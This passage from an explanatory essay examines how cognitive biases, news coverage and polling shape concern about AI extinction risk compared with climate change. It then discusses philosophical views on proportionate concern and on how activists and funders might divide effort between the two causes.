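Someone who neglects probability will fear AI about as much at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% as at the AI researchers' 10%. That fear may be too strong if the lower figure is right and too weak if the higher one is. People can also round a small chance down to nothing and stop thinking about it. Neglect of probability affects concern about climate change too, because people give harm little extra weight for being almost certain. To correct for this neglect, one can ask whether the chance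 of AI extinction is above or below the break-even probability. A person who would feel the same in either case should not use the feeling to choose between the two causes.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, compared how ordinary people and experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first and medical X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked them 20th and 7th. Two groups of features explained much of the public's ranking. The first, dread, covered dangers that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. The second, unknown risk, covered dangers that seemed new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

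Advanced AI has nearly all of these features. Climate change has several, including a threat to future generations, but it most often kills people through hot weather, which everyone has experienced. If dread alone set the level of concern, AI would probably get more than its death toll justified and heat would get less.

Slovic did not think the public was simply wrong. When researchers asked people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were fairly close to the official figures. But people used the word "risk" to cover more than deaths, such as whether the victims had agreed to take the chance and whether somebody else got the benefits. Most of us would think it worse if a factory's poison killed 100 neighbours than if 100 mountaineers fell to their deaths, and it is hard to call that a mistake, even though the death counts are the same.

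People can test whether their dread of a risk reflects a considered value by applying that value to other risks. Someone who gives AI extra weight because nobody consented to it should also give extra weight to climate change, since a farmer in Bangladesh did not consent to other countries' emissions. Someone who gives AI extra weight because extinction would also prevent future lives should check whether the estimate of expected harm already includes those lives, to avoid counting them twice.

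People's feelings about a technology also affect how risky they think it is, a tendency called the affect heuristic. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) describes how learning that something is beneficial makes people like it more and so judge it less dangerous, while learning that it is risky makes them judge its benefits as smaller. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may therefore underestimate the risk from superintelligence, and someone who resents a nearby data centre may overestimate it, although neither experience is evidence about extinction.

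### Which disasters reach the news

Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) checked which of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 appeared on American network television. To have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption, a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people. An eruption happens on a particular day and provides dramatic pictures, while a famine goes on for months.

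"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" also examines whether coverage affected how the US government gave relief. Worse disasters get more coverage and more relief, so the paper looks at disasters that happened when other stories, such as the Olympic Games, filled the broadcasts. These disasters got less coverage, and the government was also less likely to send relief, although the Olympics had nothing to do with how much help the victims needed. This suggests that coverage influences relief. The main doubt is that the same events may also have distracted officials directly, in which case some of the effect would not come from television coverage.

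Heat deaths are more like famine deaths than volcano deaths, because most victims die indoors over several days and statisticians often count them months later. Floods and wildfires get pictures on the evening news, so coverage of climate change probably favours them. There are no pictures of an AI catastrophe, but editors could tie Coxon's warning to a particular day. Coverage like this can also start an availability cascade.

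A reader can correct for some of this by using yearly death totals instead of that week's top news story. This works for heat, floods and disease, but not for human extinction, which would have a yearly total of zero until it happened. A reader therefore has to judge the risk of extinction from AI by the reasons people give.

### What the latest polls show

Polls from 2025 suggest that climate change still worried more people around the world than AI did. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries that spring. In the median country, 67% called climate change a major threat to their country, while 34% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. These questions aren't equivalent, since someone can be equally excited and concerned about AI and still see it as a major threat. Americans were among the most worried about AI; 50% said they were more concerned than excited,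 up from 37% in 2021.

In the United States, levels of concern about the two risks were closer. In a Gallup poll in March 2025, 48% of Americans expected global warming to pose a serious threat to them in their lifetime, the highest figure Gallup had recorded. That June, 43% told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. In 2026, worry about AI seems to have moved ahead on some questions, as in Chapman University's survey of fears. By the end of September, the share concerned about human survival because of AI was 73% in Quinnipiac's polling.

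The jump from 43% to 73% probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, because the pollsters and the wording were different. Quinnipiac also asked its question while Coxon's warning was in the news, so some of the increase may fade. The best comparison on a single question is an old one from April 2023, when YouGov asked Americans about several possible causes of human extinction. It found that 52% were concerned about climate change and 46% about AI.

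All of these polls measure how many people worry, but they show very little about how much each person worries or what anyone would do. If 73% of people are mildly uneasy about AI and 60% are seriously afraid of climate change, total concern about climate change is greater, though headlines would rank it second. The polls therefore give a rough ranking of the two risks, but they can't show whether concern is ten times too high or too low.

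### The direction of each error

| Error | Effect on concern about climate change | Effect on concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope insensitivity and numbing | Lowers it, because millions of deaths feel like thousands | Lowers it, perhaps by more, because the worst case is larger |
| Preference for saving a large share | Lowers it for policies that prevent a small part of the total | Lowers it for small cuts in the risk, but raises it for plans that promise to remove the risk |
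| Neglect of probability | Lowers it, because near-certain harm gets little extra worry | Raises it if the chance is small, but lowers it if people round the chance to zero |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Lowers it for heat, but raises it for the collapse of civilisation | Raises it |
| News selection | Lowers it for heat and hunger, but raises it after floods and fires | Raises it after public warnings, but lowers it when nothing visible happens |

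These directions are partly inferences, because most of the experiments were about birds, refugees or electric shocks. Nobody knows the relative sizes of the errors either, so counting the entries in a column can't show whether concern about AI is too high or too low overall.

Scope insensitivity, the error that AI campaigners mention most, works against whichever risk is larger. Under the 0.32 rule, a risk with ten times the expected deaths of another feels only about twice as bad. The error is less useful to AI campaigners than it looks, because people have to decide which risk is larger before they can say which one it favors. AI is the larger risk if we use Bressler's estimate of climate deaths and the AI researchers' 10%, but climate change is larger if we use Parncutt's estimate and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

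A sceptic can attribute fear of AI to dread, and a campaigner can attribute the sceptic's calm to numbing, but both could say this whether or not AI was dangerous. Showing that a belief is wrong requires looking at the evidence for it.

### Whether people can correct these errors

Presenting the numbers differently works fairly well while people are looking at them. In the experiment on wars that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite, numbing almost disappeared when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. The exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, so twice as many deaths felt almost twice as bad. The side-by-side list of treatments and the comparisons with car accidents helped similarly. None of these studies shows that the effect lasts afterwards.

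Teaching people about an error in their giving can make them more consistent but less generous. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one girl in Mali gave about $2.80, and people who read statistics about millions gave about $1.20. When the researchers first taught other participants that people usually give more to identified victims, donations to the girl fell to about $1.40, but donations in response to the statistics hardly rose. An AI campaigner who tells climate activists that their sympathy for flood victims is a bias might likewise turn them away from climate activism without drawing them to AI activism.

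Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that a single session with an educational computer game reduced several biases by about a third, and most of the improvement remained two months later. The biases included looking only for evidence that supports one's own view. The researchers did not test scope insensitivity or dread.

Giving people facts about a risk seems to change their worry only slightly. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People raised their estimates of the agreement and became a little more worried, but their support for public action did not increase. A single sentence is a weak test of what information can do, but campaigners use similarly short messages on placards.

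*Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2013) looks for ways to make genocide feel real and concludes that feelings will never be reliable enough. It calls for laws and institutions that commit governments to act on a reasoned analysis of their obligations. This makes sense for climate change and AI too, since an official with a table of expected deaths can act on the difference between 80 million and 8 billion without having to feel it. But institutions make some of the same errors. US officials deciding on disaster relief had reports on what the victims needed, and they still sent less when the Olympics were on television.

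## Deciding what proportion asks of a person and of a movement

People who ask for proportion may mean that feelings about a risk should match its importance, that attention should, or that action should. One can accept any of these claims without the others. An official with a table of expected deaths can act sensibly while feeling very little, and someone else can lie awake over a risk and do nothing about it. Philosophers usually discuss proportionate concern as a feeling whose strength matches the importance of its object relative to other objects.

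### How strongly to feel about each risk

The philosopher Thomas Hurka set out a strict version of this idea in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). He thinks it is good in itself to love good things and hate evils, and that an ideal person divides this love in proportion to value. If one thing is n times as good as another, loving it more or less than n times as intensely is a flaw. *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka 2010) applies the same rule to evils. If one person's pain is five times as intense as another's, it should ideally distress us five times as much. Someone who is only four times as distressed by it falls slightly short of the ideal but has no vice. Only large disproportions are vices, such as caring more about one's own mild pleasure than about a vastly greater pleasure for others.

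Small disproportions also change few decisions. Hurka imagines a woman who cares 30% more about her own good than about other people's. She would choose nine units of good for herself over ten for someone else, but she would give up seven so that the other person could have ten. A campaigner who feels 30% more strongly about a death from flooding than about a death from AI will pick the wrong cause only when the two are nearly equal. The AI researchers' estimate of the risk is 26 times the superforecasters', so a mistake about the facts could easily matter more than this bias.

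Many people think it is right to care more about whoever is near. Robert Adams objected to Hurka in 2006 that a person who cared equally about everyone would not care enough about anyone. He also thinks a father should want the best life for each of his two daughters equally, even if one could live a life twice as good as the other's. Bradley, in *A Theory of Virtue*, a review of Adams's book, reports that Hurka answered the first objection by saying that the well-being of people close to me has more value relative to me, so my extra concern for them is proportionate. This reply would justify a parent's extra concern, and perhaps that of a campaigner whose own town floods. It is less help in choosing between two global risks, because an AI catastrophe would kill the campaigner's family too.

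Concern might also have a ceiling. In *What Virtue Adds to Value*, Pettigrove (2022) points out that good parents do not love a ten-year-old more than a four-year-old, though the older child has more developed qualities. But he agrees that something is wrong with a person who loves a cup of coffee as much as a child. He suggests that a thing must have some level of value before a given attitude is fitting, and that a stronger attitude may become necessary only above some higher level. In between, we do not have to feel more strongly about the more valuable thing. If a disaster that kills 80 million people and one that kills 8 billion fall in the same range, equal horror at both is fitting.

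A ceiling on horror would excuse some of the numbing that psychologists have measured, at least as a matter of feeling. But the extra deaths would still matter, and anyone who uses the ceiling to justify equal effort needs a separate argument.

Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, derive a different limit from the fact that people can only care so much in total. They define a thing's importance as the most that one may fittingly care about it:

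I(f) = NM(f) / NM(U)

NM(f), the "normative mass" of f, is how much f contains of whatever matters in itself, such as joy and suffering. NM(U) is the normative mass of the whole universe. If attitudes should be proportional to normative mass and a person's capacity to care is limited, giving one thing more than its share leaves too little for the rest. Suppose only AI and climate change mattered, and AI mattered three times as much. Then nobody should give climate change more than a quarter of their concern. Adding wars and famines would shrink both shares but leave the ratio at three to one, so other problems don't justify neglecting either risk.

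Lovett and Riedener consider the objection that requiring proportionate concern leaves too little freedom. Someone may reasonably care a great deal about economic injustice in England, even if malaria matters more. They offer a looser rule that concern must not be too far out of proportion. If malaria matters twice as much and the rule allows a fourfold departure, a person may care up to twice as much about the injustice as about malaria. If AI mattered ten times as much as climate change, the same rule would require a person to care at least two and a half times as much about AI. They also suggest that having cared about something in the past can give it more weight for that person now. This suggestion seems too generous, because a campaigner could justify almost any ratio by having campaigned for long enough.

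An activist who cares "too much" about one risk may not have to care less about it. Bradley suggests that the right strength of concern could depend on each thing's own value. If so, someone who cares fully about one good and can't find enough feeling for another has no reason to care less about the first. A climate campaigner who hardly thinks about AI would then have too little concern about AI and the right amount about the climate. The surveys from the pandemic also suggest that most people are not at the limit of their worry, since they became more worried about COVID-19 without becoming less worried about the climate. They may therefore be able to restore proportion by adding concern.

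Nobody will get very close to the ideal. Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, argues that feeling nothing can be as unfitting as feeling too little. If a hurricane is about to destroy your home town, a twinge of fear is too weak a response, and no fear at all can hardly be better. But he thinks there are far more occasions for fitting emotion than a limited person can respond to, and that failing to respond is often blameless. Someone accused of feeling too little about AI therefore probably does feel too little, but so does nearly everybody, about AI and most other serious dangers.

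Feelings also change for reasons unrelated to the danger. Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, argues that emotions such as grief and anger have to reset periodically for purely functional reasons. A scientist who no longer feels the alarm she felt about the climate in 1995 may have got used to the danger. Hurka (1997), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue*, adds that people who cannot control slightly disproportionate attitudes do no wrong by having them. People usually have more control over what they do. In the forum post *A million is made out of a million ones*, the writer feels much the same about 10³⁰ happy people as about 10⁵², but thinks that action should follow the numbers.

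### What a person should attend to

Watzl, in *The Ethics of Attention*, describes attention as a ranking of everything in a person's mind at a given moment. At a concert, for example, hearing the drums may rank above hearing the guitar, and both above seeing the audience. He thinks "twice as much attention" probably has no meaning in such a ranking, though one thing can rank far above another if many others come between them. We can count the minutes someone spends reading about AI, or the articles a newspaper prints, but we probably can't say that AI should occupy a mind ten times as much as climate change.

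Watzl also separates norms that judge attention by its results from norms that judge it in itself. Judged by results, attention should go where it helps. A baker needs to know enough about both risks to vote sensibly and to recognise a chance to do something useful, but another hundred hours of reading may only make the baker sleep worse. A newspaper editor's attention affects what a million people hear about, and a minister's affects which laws get written. Keeping attention roughly in proportion is therefore much more important for editors and ministers than for bakers.

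A University of Oslo press article on Watzl's work gives the example of someone who watches a cat video instead of fighting world poverty. This person loses time, and someone who thought about poverty all evening without acting would help nobody either.

Some failures of attention may be bad in themselves. Watzl cites Lawrence Blum's example of John and Joan, who see a woman with a heavy shopping bag on the subway. Both are aware of her, but only Joan is struck by her discomfort. Blum thinks this reveals a defect in John's character, apart from any difference in what the two then do. A person who never notices that heat or floods kill people may have the same defect. But John overlooks the woman's discomfort altogether, so we can't use his case to work out the ratio in which a person should divide attention between risks they have noticed.

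People also need to pay attention to know things. In another of Watzl's examples, a doctor glances at an X-ray and concludes, correctly, that her patient doesn't have cancer. A closer look would have revealed a harmless lump and given her reason to doubt this, so one might say that she doesn't know the patient is healthy. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction from AI after reading one headline is in much the same position, even if extinction never happens. Hurka thinks that caring about goods and evils includes making sure one knows about them, and that a person can be to blame for not looking.

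### Freedom to choose a cause

If people always had to do the most good possible, activists would have to work wherever one more activist would achieve the most, whatever they enjoyed. Samuel Scheffler rejected this requirement in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He thinks each of us has a prerogative to give our own interests extra weight. A person may choose the less good option unless the extra good from the better one is more than M times what that person would lose by choosing it. Suppose M is 100, and an activist would lose friendships worth one unit of well-being to her if she moved from a climate group to an AI group. She may stay if moving would do 50 more units of good for others, but she has to move if it would do 500 more.

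Scheffler's prerogative does less to justify staying with a cause when an activist would lose nothing by switching. Many people could march on the same Saturdays for a different cause and enjoy it as much. Theron Pummer argued in 2016 that even if someone is free not to give to charity, it may be wrong for them to give to the less effective of two charities when giving to the better one costs no more. Similarly, nobody has to run into a burning building, but someone who does and can carry out two children as easily as one should not leave the second behind.

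Applied strictly, this reasoning has the odd result that people may stay at home but may not march for the lesser cause, even though marching does more good. A critic who wants to reduce harm should be careful not to shame marchers into staying at home.

In her essay "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf described people whose every action is as morally good as possible. They would have no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand, and Wolf doubts that anyone should want to be like them. Her argument supports limiting how many evenings a person gives to activism, but it offers much weaker support for spending those evenings on a less useful campaign.

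Pettigrove defends that choice more directly. He imagines Joan, who spends thirty years studying medieval Welsh literature because it fascinates her. At her retirement, nobody asks whether she could have found a worthier career, and he thinks they are right not to. People choose their work by what they are good at, what is open to them and what interests them. They also can't compare many careers well, because they often learn what is valuable in one only after years in it.

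The comparison with activism is imperfect. Joan's colleagues praise her scholarship, whereas a campaigner usually claims to be preventing deaths, so it is fair to ask whether another campaign would prevent more. But when nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much good either campaign would do, people can reasonably choose the one that interests them more, especially since bored volunteers tend to leave.

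### A hundred people and two risks

A group can divide its effort in proportion to the risks even if none of its members does. Suppose 100 people care about two risks, returns to effort are logarithmic, and the larger risk has three times the weight of the smaller one. Under the earlier allocation rule, 75 people should work on the larger risk and 25 on the smaller, and each person can work on only one. If everyone instead split their own time three to one, the total hours spent on each risk would be the same, but each person would have to learn two subjects and attend two sets of meetings. Seeing one person march only about the climate is therefore almost no evidence that overall effort is out of proportion.

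It also means that a person's actions need not match their feelings. Each of the 25 can believe the other risk is three times as important, care about it three times as much, and still be right to stay where they are.

Now suppose that the numbers are the wrong way round, with 25 people on the larger risk and 75 on the smaller. One more person would do nine times as much good on the larger risk. If all 75 see this and move on the same day, nobody is left on the smaller risk. Even if one person stays behind, the result is slightly worse than if nobody had moved:

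| What the 75 do | Larger risk | Smaller risk | People's work wasted, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 25 | 75 | 42 |
| 74 move | 99 | 1 | 45 |
| 50 move | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Each rolls a die and moves on 3 or higher | Usually 67–83 | Usually 17–33 | 2 or less |

After 74 people have moved, the smaller risk is the neglected one, and anyone who follows the same advice will move back. People could avoid this by moving one at a time and checking the numbers before each move, so that they stop after the fiftieth person leaves. This requires an up-to-date count, which real movements do not have. The most detailed count of AI safety staff, for example, dates from September 2025.

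Rolling a die needs less coordination, because no one has to know what any other individual decides. Each person moves with a probability of two-thirds, so about 50 of the 75 go, and around 95% of the time the number is between 42 and 58. People still need to know the starting numbers and roughly how many others are following the rule. If only ten of the 75 are willing to consider moving, all ten should go, because the larger risk will still have just 35 people. A friend can therefore privately advise someone to work on the neglected risk, but an adviser whom everyone follows cannot give the same advice.

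A lottery gives everyone the same chance of being chosen but doesn't account for what each person would lose. It would be better if the 50 who moved were those with the fewest ties to their present group, or the most useful skills for the other one. People may exaggerate their own ties, though, and if all 75 decide that somebody else should go, nothing changes. The complaint that the smaller risk has 50 people too many is then correct, even though it doesn't show which people should have left.

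The distinction between individuals and populations also applies to organisations. A group such as PauseAI is like one of the 100 people and has no obligation to run a climate programme. A parliament, or a foundation that says it wants to reduce the world's greatest dangers, is more like all 100. If it works on only one risk, it can't assume that somebody else is covering the other.

### Reasons to depart from proportion

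People who have helped cause a harm usually have a stronger duty to prevent it than bystanders do. Bressler estimates that the lifetime emissions of three and a half Americans cause one death, or about 0.29 deaths per American. That gives Americans a reason to act on climate change even if AI were the larger risk. An engineer who trains powerful AI models has a similar reason to work on making them safe. But this duty only covers people's own share of the harm, so it doesn't require someone who has made up for 0.29 deaths to campaign on climate for life.

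Skill can outweigh a large imbalance. In the example of 100 people, when only 25 work on the larger risk, one more volunteer does nine times as much good there as on the smaller one. A climate lawyer who is ten times as useful as the average volunteer on the smaller risk, but only average on the larger one, should stay. Her case for staying gets stronger as others move to the larger risk, because the advantage of moving shrinks. But few people are ten times as useful as the average volunteer, and people are tempted to overrate the skills they already have.

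Urgency matters most to people who are nearby. If a river bursts its banks tonight, an AI campaigner who lives beside it should fill sandbags. Hurka notes that in ordinary morality, preferring a trivial good of one's own to a much greater good for someone else is clearly wrong when that person is immediately present, but less clearly wrong when they are far away. Such an emergency justifies leaving other work until the water goes down, but not a permanent share of effort. Someone who has already considered a risk's deadline when dividing up effort should not add more for urgency.

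It is harder to say how much priority present victims should have over possible future ones. Some followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Suppose a million people each face a 5% chance of dying in floods, and all 8 billion people face a 1% chance of dying because of AI. The expected death toll is 50,000 from the floods and 80 million from AI. Someone who compares individual claims would still help the flood victims first, because each of them has the stronger claim.

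Many people find it attractive to give priority to whoever faces the greatest risk, because no one's claim can then be outweighed by adding up the smaller claims of others. But the same reasoning would put one person with a 5% chance of dying ahead of 8 billion people who each have a 4% chance, and few of us could accept that. A compromise is to give some extra weight to those in the greatest danger while still counting how many people are at risk.

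Campaigners who argue for climate work by pointing to present victims should be careful about which work that argument supports. Flood walls and cool rooms protect people now, but most of the deaths prevented by cutting emissions would come decades later, many among people not yet born. An AI catastrophe in the next ten years would kill people who are alive today, and they have claims too. The distinction between present and future victims therefore applies within each cause at least as much as between the two.

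### Dividing effort between moral outlooks

Some disagreements about proportion come from different moral outlooks, so better estimates of harm won't settle them. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the large American funder Open Philanthropy, proposed handling such disagreements through worldview diversification. Under this approach, a funder gives a substantial budget to each outlook it finds highly plausible and spends each budget as well as possible by that outlook's standards.

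An invented example shows how diversification differs from averaging across outlooks. A funder can pay for a climate project that prevents 200,000 deaths or an AI project that cuts the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. If only people now alive count, the AI project saves 80,000 expected lives, fewer than the climate project. If future people count too, on the earlier assumption that extinction would cost 108 billion lives, it saves 1.08 million. A funder who gives the second outlook a 20% chance of being right would average these figures to 280,000 and choose the AI project every time, despite being 80% confident in the outlook that favours the climate project. Diversification would keep a budget for both.

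Karnofsky gave several reasons for dividing money among different outlooks. Each outlook's best projects run out, so the last million dollars does less than the first. A funder that has staff and knowledge in several areas can change its mind more easily. And people with different outlooks might well agree in advance to share the money if they didn't know which of them would control it.

Critics reply that a funder who diversifies knowingly gives up expected good. In the invented choice, each climate project it funds instead of an AI project saves 80,000 fewer lives by the funder's own average. The funder can answer that the average assumes a common scale for comparing the two outlooks, and that this assumption is doubtful.

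In 2023, the researcher Nuño Sempere pointed out another problem with the simple version, in which each cause gets a fixed sum every year. If there are many good climate projects this year and many good AI projects next year, fixed budgets waste opportunities in both years. Both causes would do better if money from the AI budget were lent to climate projects this year and repaid next year. This is a good reason to allow loans, but the case for separate budgets remains mostly intact.

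The budgets also depend on how the funder divides up outlooks. Suppose it gives half of its money to an outlook on which only people now alive matter and half to one on which future people matter too. If it then splits the second outlook in two, one focused on extinction and one on permanent tyranny, and gives all three equal budgets, the outlooks that include future people get two-thirds of the money instead of half, for no good reason. Weighting each outlook by its plausibility avoids this, but the budgets then depend on weights that nobody knows how to check.

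Diversification is much less useful to a single activist. One person has too little spare time to use up a cause's best opportunities, and splitting that time makes it harder to become good at anything. A person torn between two outlooks could pick one at random. If 100 people equally torn between them did this, about half would choose each, which is roughly the split a funder would get by giving both equal budgets.

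### "Why do you not protest about X instead?"

Campaigners on almost any cause hear this question. It is a fallacy when used as an argument against the cause itself. Climate change may deserve more marchers than AI does, but that is no evidence that AI is safe or that a proposed AI law would fail. The question is nearly as weak an argument against one person's choice of cause, because that person may be one of the 25 who should stay where they are. If critics persuaded all 25 to switch, nobody would be left working on the smaller risk.

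The question has force when a campaigner relies on a general principle and then ignores it elsewhere. Suppose a man says AI companies must stop because nobody consented to the danger, but defends a coal plant whose emissions will kill people who never consented either. He has to find a relevant difference between the two or give up the principle. Prideaux makes this kind of complaint about people reacting differently to the same death toll from AI and from climate change.

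People can have a double standard for evidence too. Watzl describes a prejudiced employer who dwells on the strong parts of one group's résumés and the weak parts of another's. Someone who rejects every estimate of the risk of extinction from AI as guesswork, but repeats Parncutt's estimate of a billion climate deaths without a caveat, treats evidence in much the same way. So does someone who accepts a survey's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction but dismisses Parncutt because he is a musicologist.

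One can test for a double standard by changing who is responsible and leaving everything else the same. If a campaigner protests when a foreign company releases a dangerous model but stays silent when a domestic company releases a similar one, neither skill nor urgency explains the difference. A single silence proves little, since people are busy and miss things, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when the campaigner stays silent five times and always about the same side. The test works even if the critic alleging a double standard does nothing about either danger. Such a critic probably just wants the protest to stop, but may still have found a real inconsistency.

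How fully campaigners must justify their choice of cause depends on what they ask of other people. Someone who gives only their own time can reasonably say "I know about power grids" or "my town floods", and doesn't have to rank the world's dangers. They still shouldn't play down the other risk to protect their own cause. Someone who wants a government to move money from one risk to the other has to defend the comparison with estimates of the harm from each and of what the money would achieve against each. The survey respondent who wanted resources moved from AI to climate change therefore has to give a fuller justification than Chatonsky, who asked for new AI institutions without asking to take anything from climate.

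If the double standard turns out to be real, the campaigner has to change something, but not necessarily the original protest. A woman might oppose one coal plant but spare an equally dirty one because her brother works there. She could become consistent by dropping her campaign or by opposing both plants, but only opposing both would prevent any deaths.
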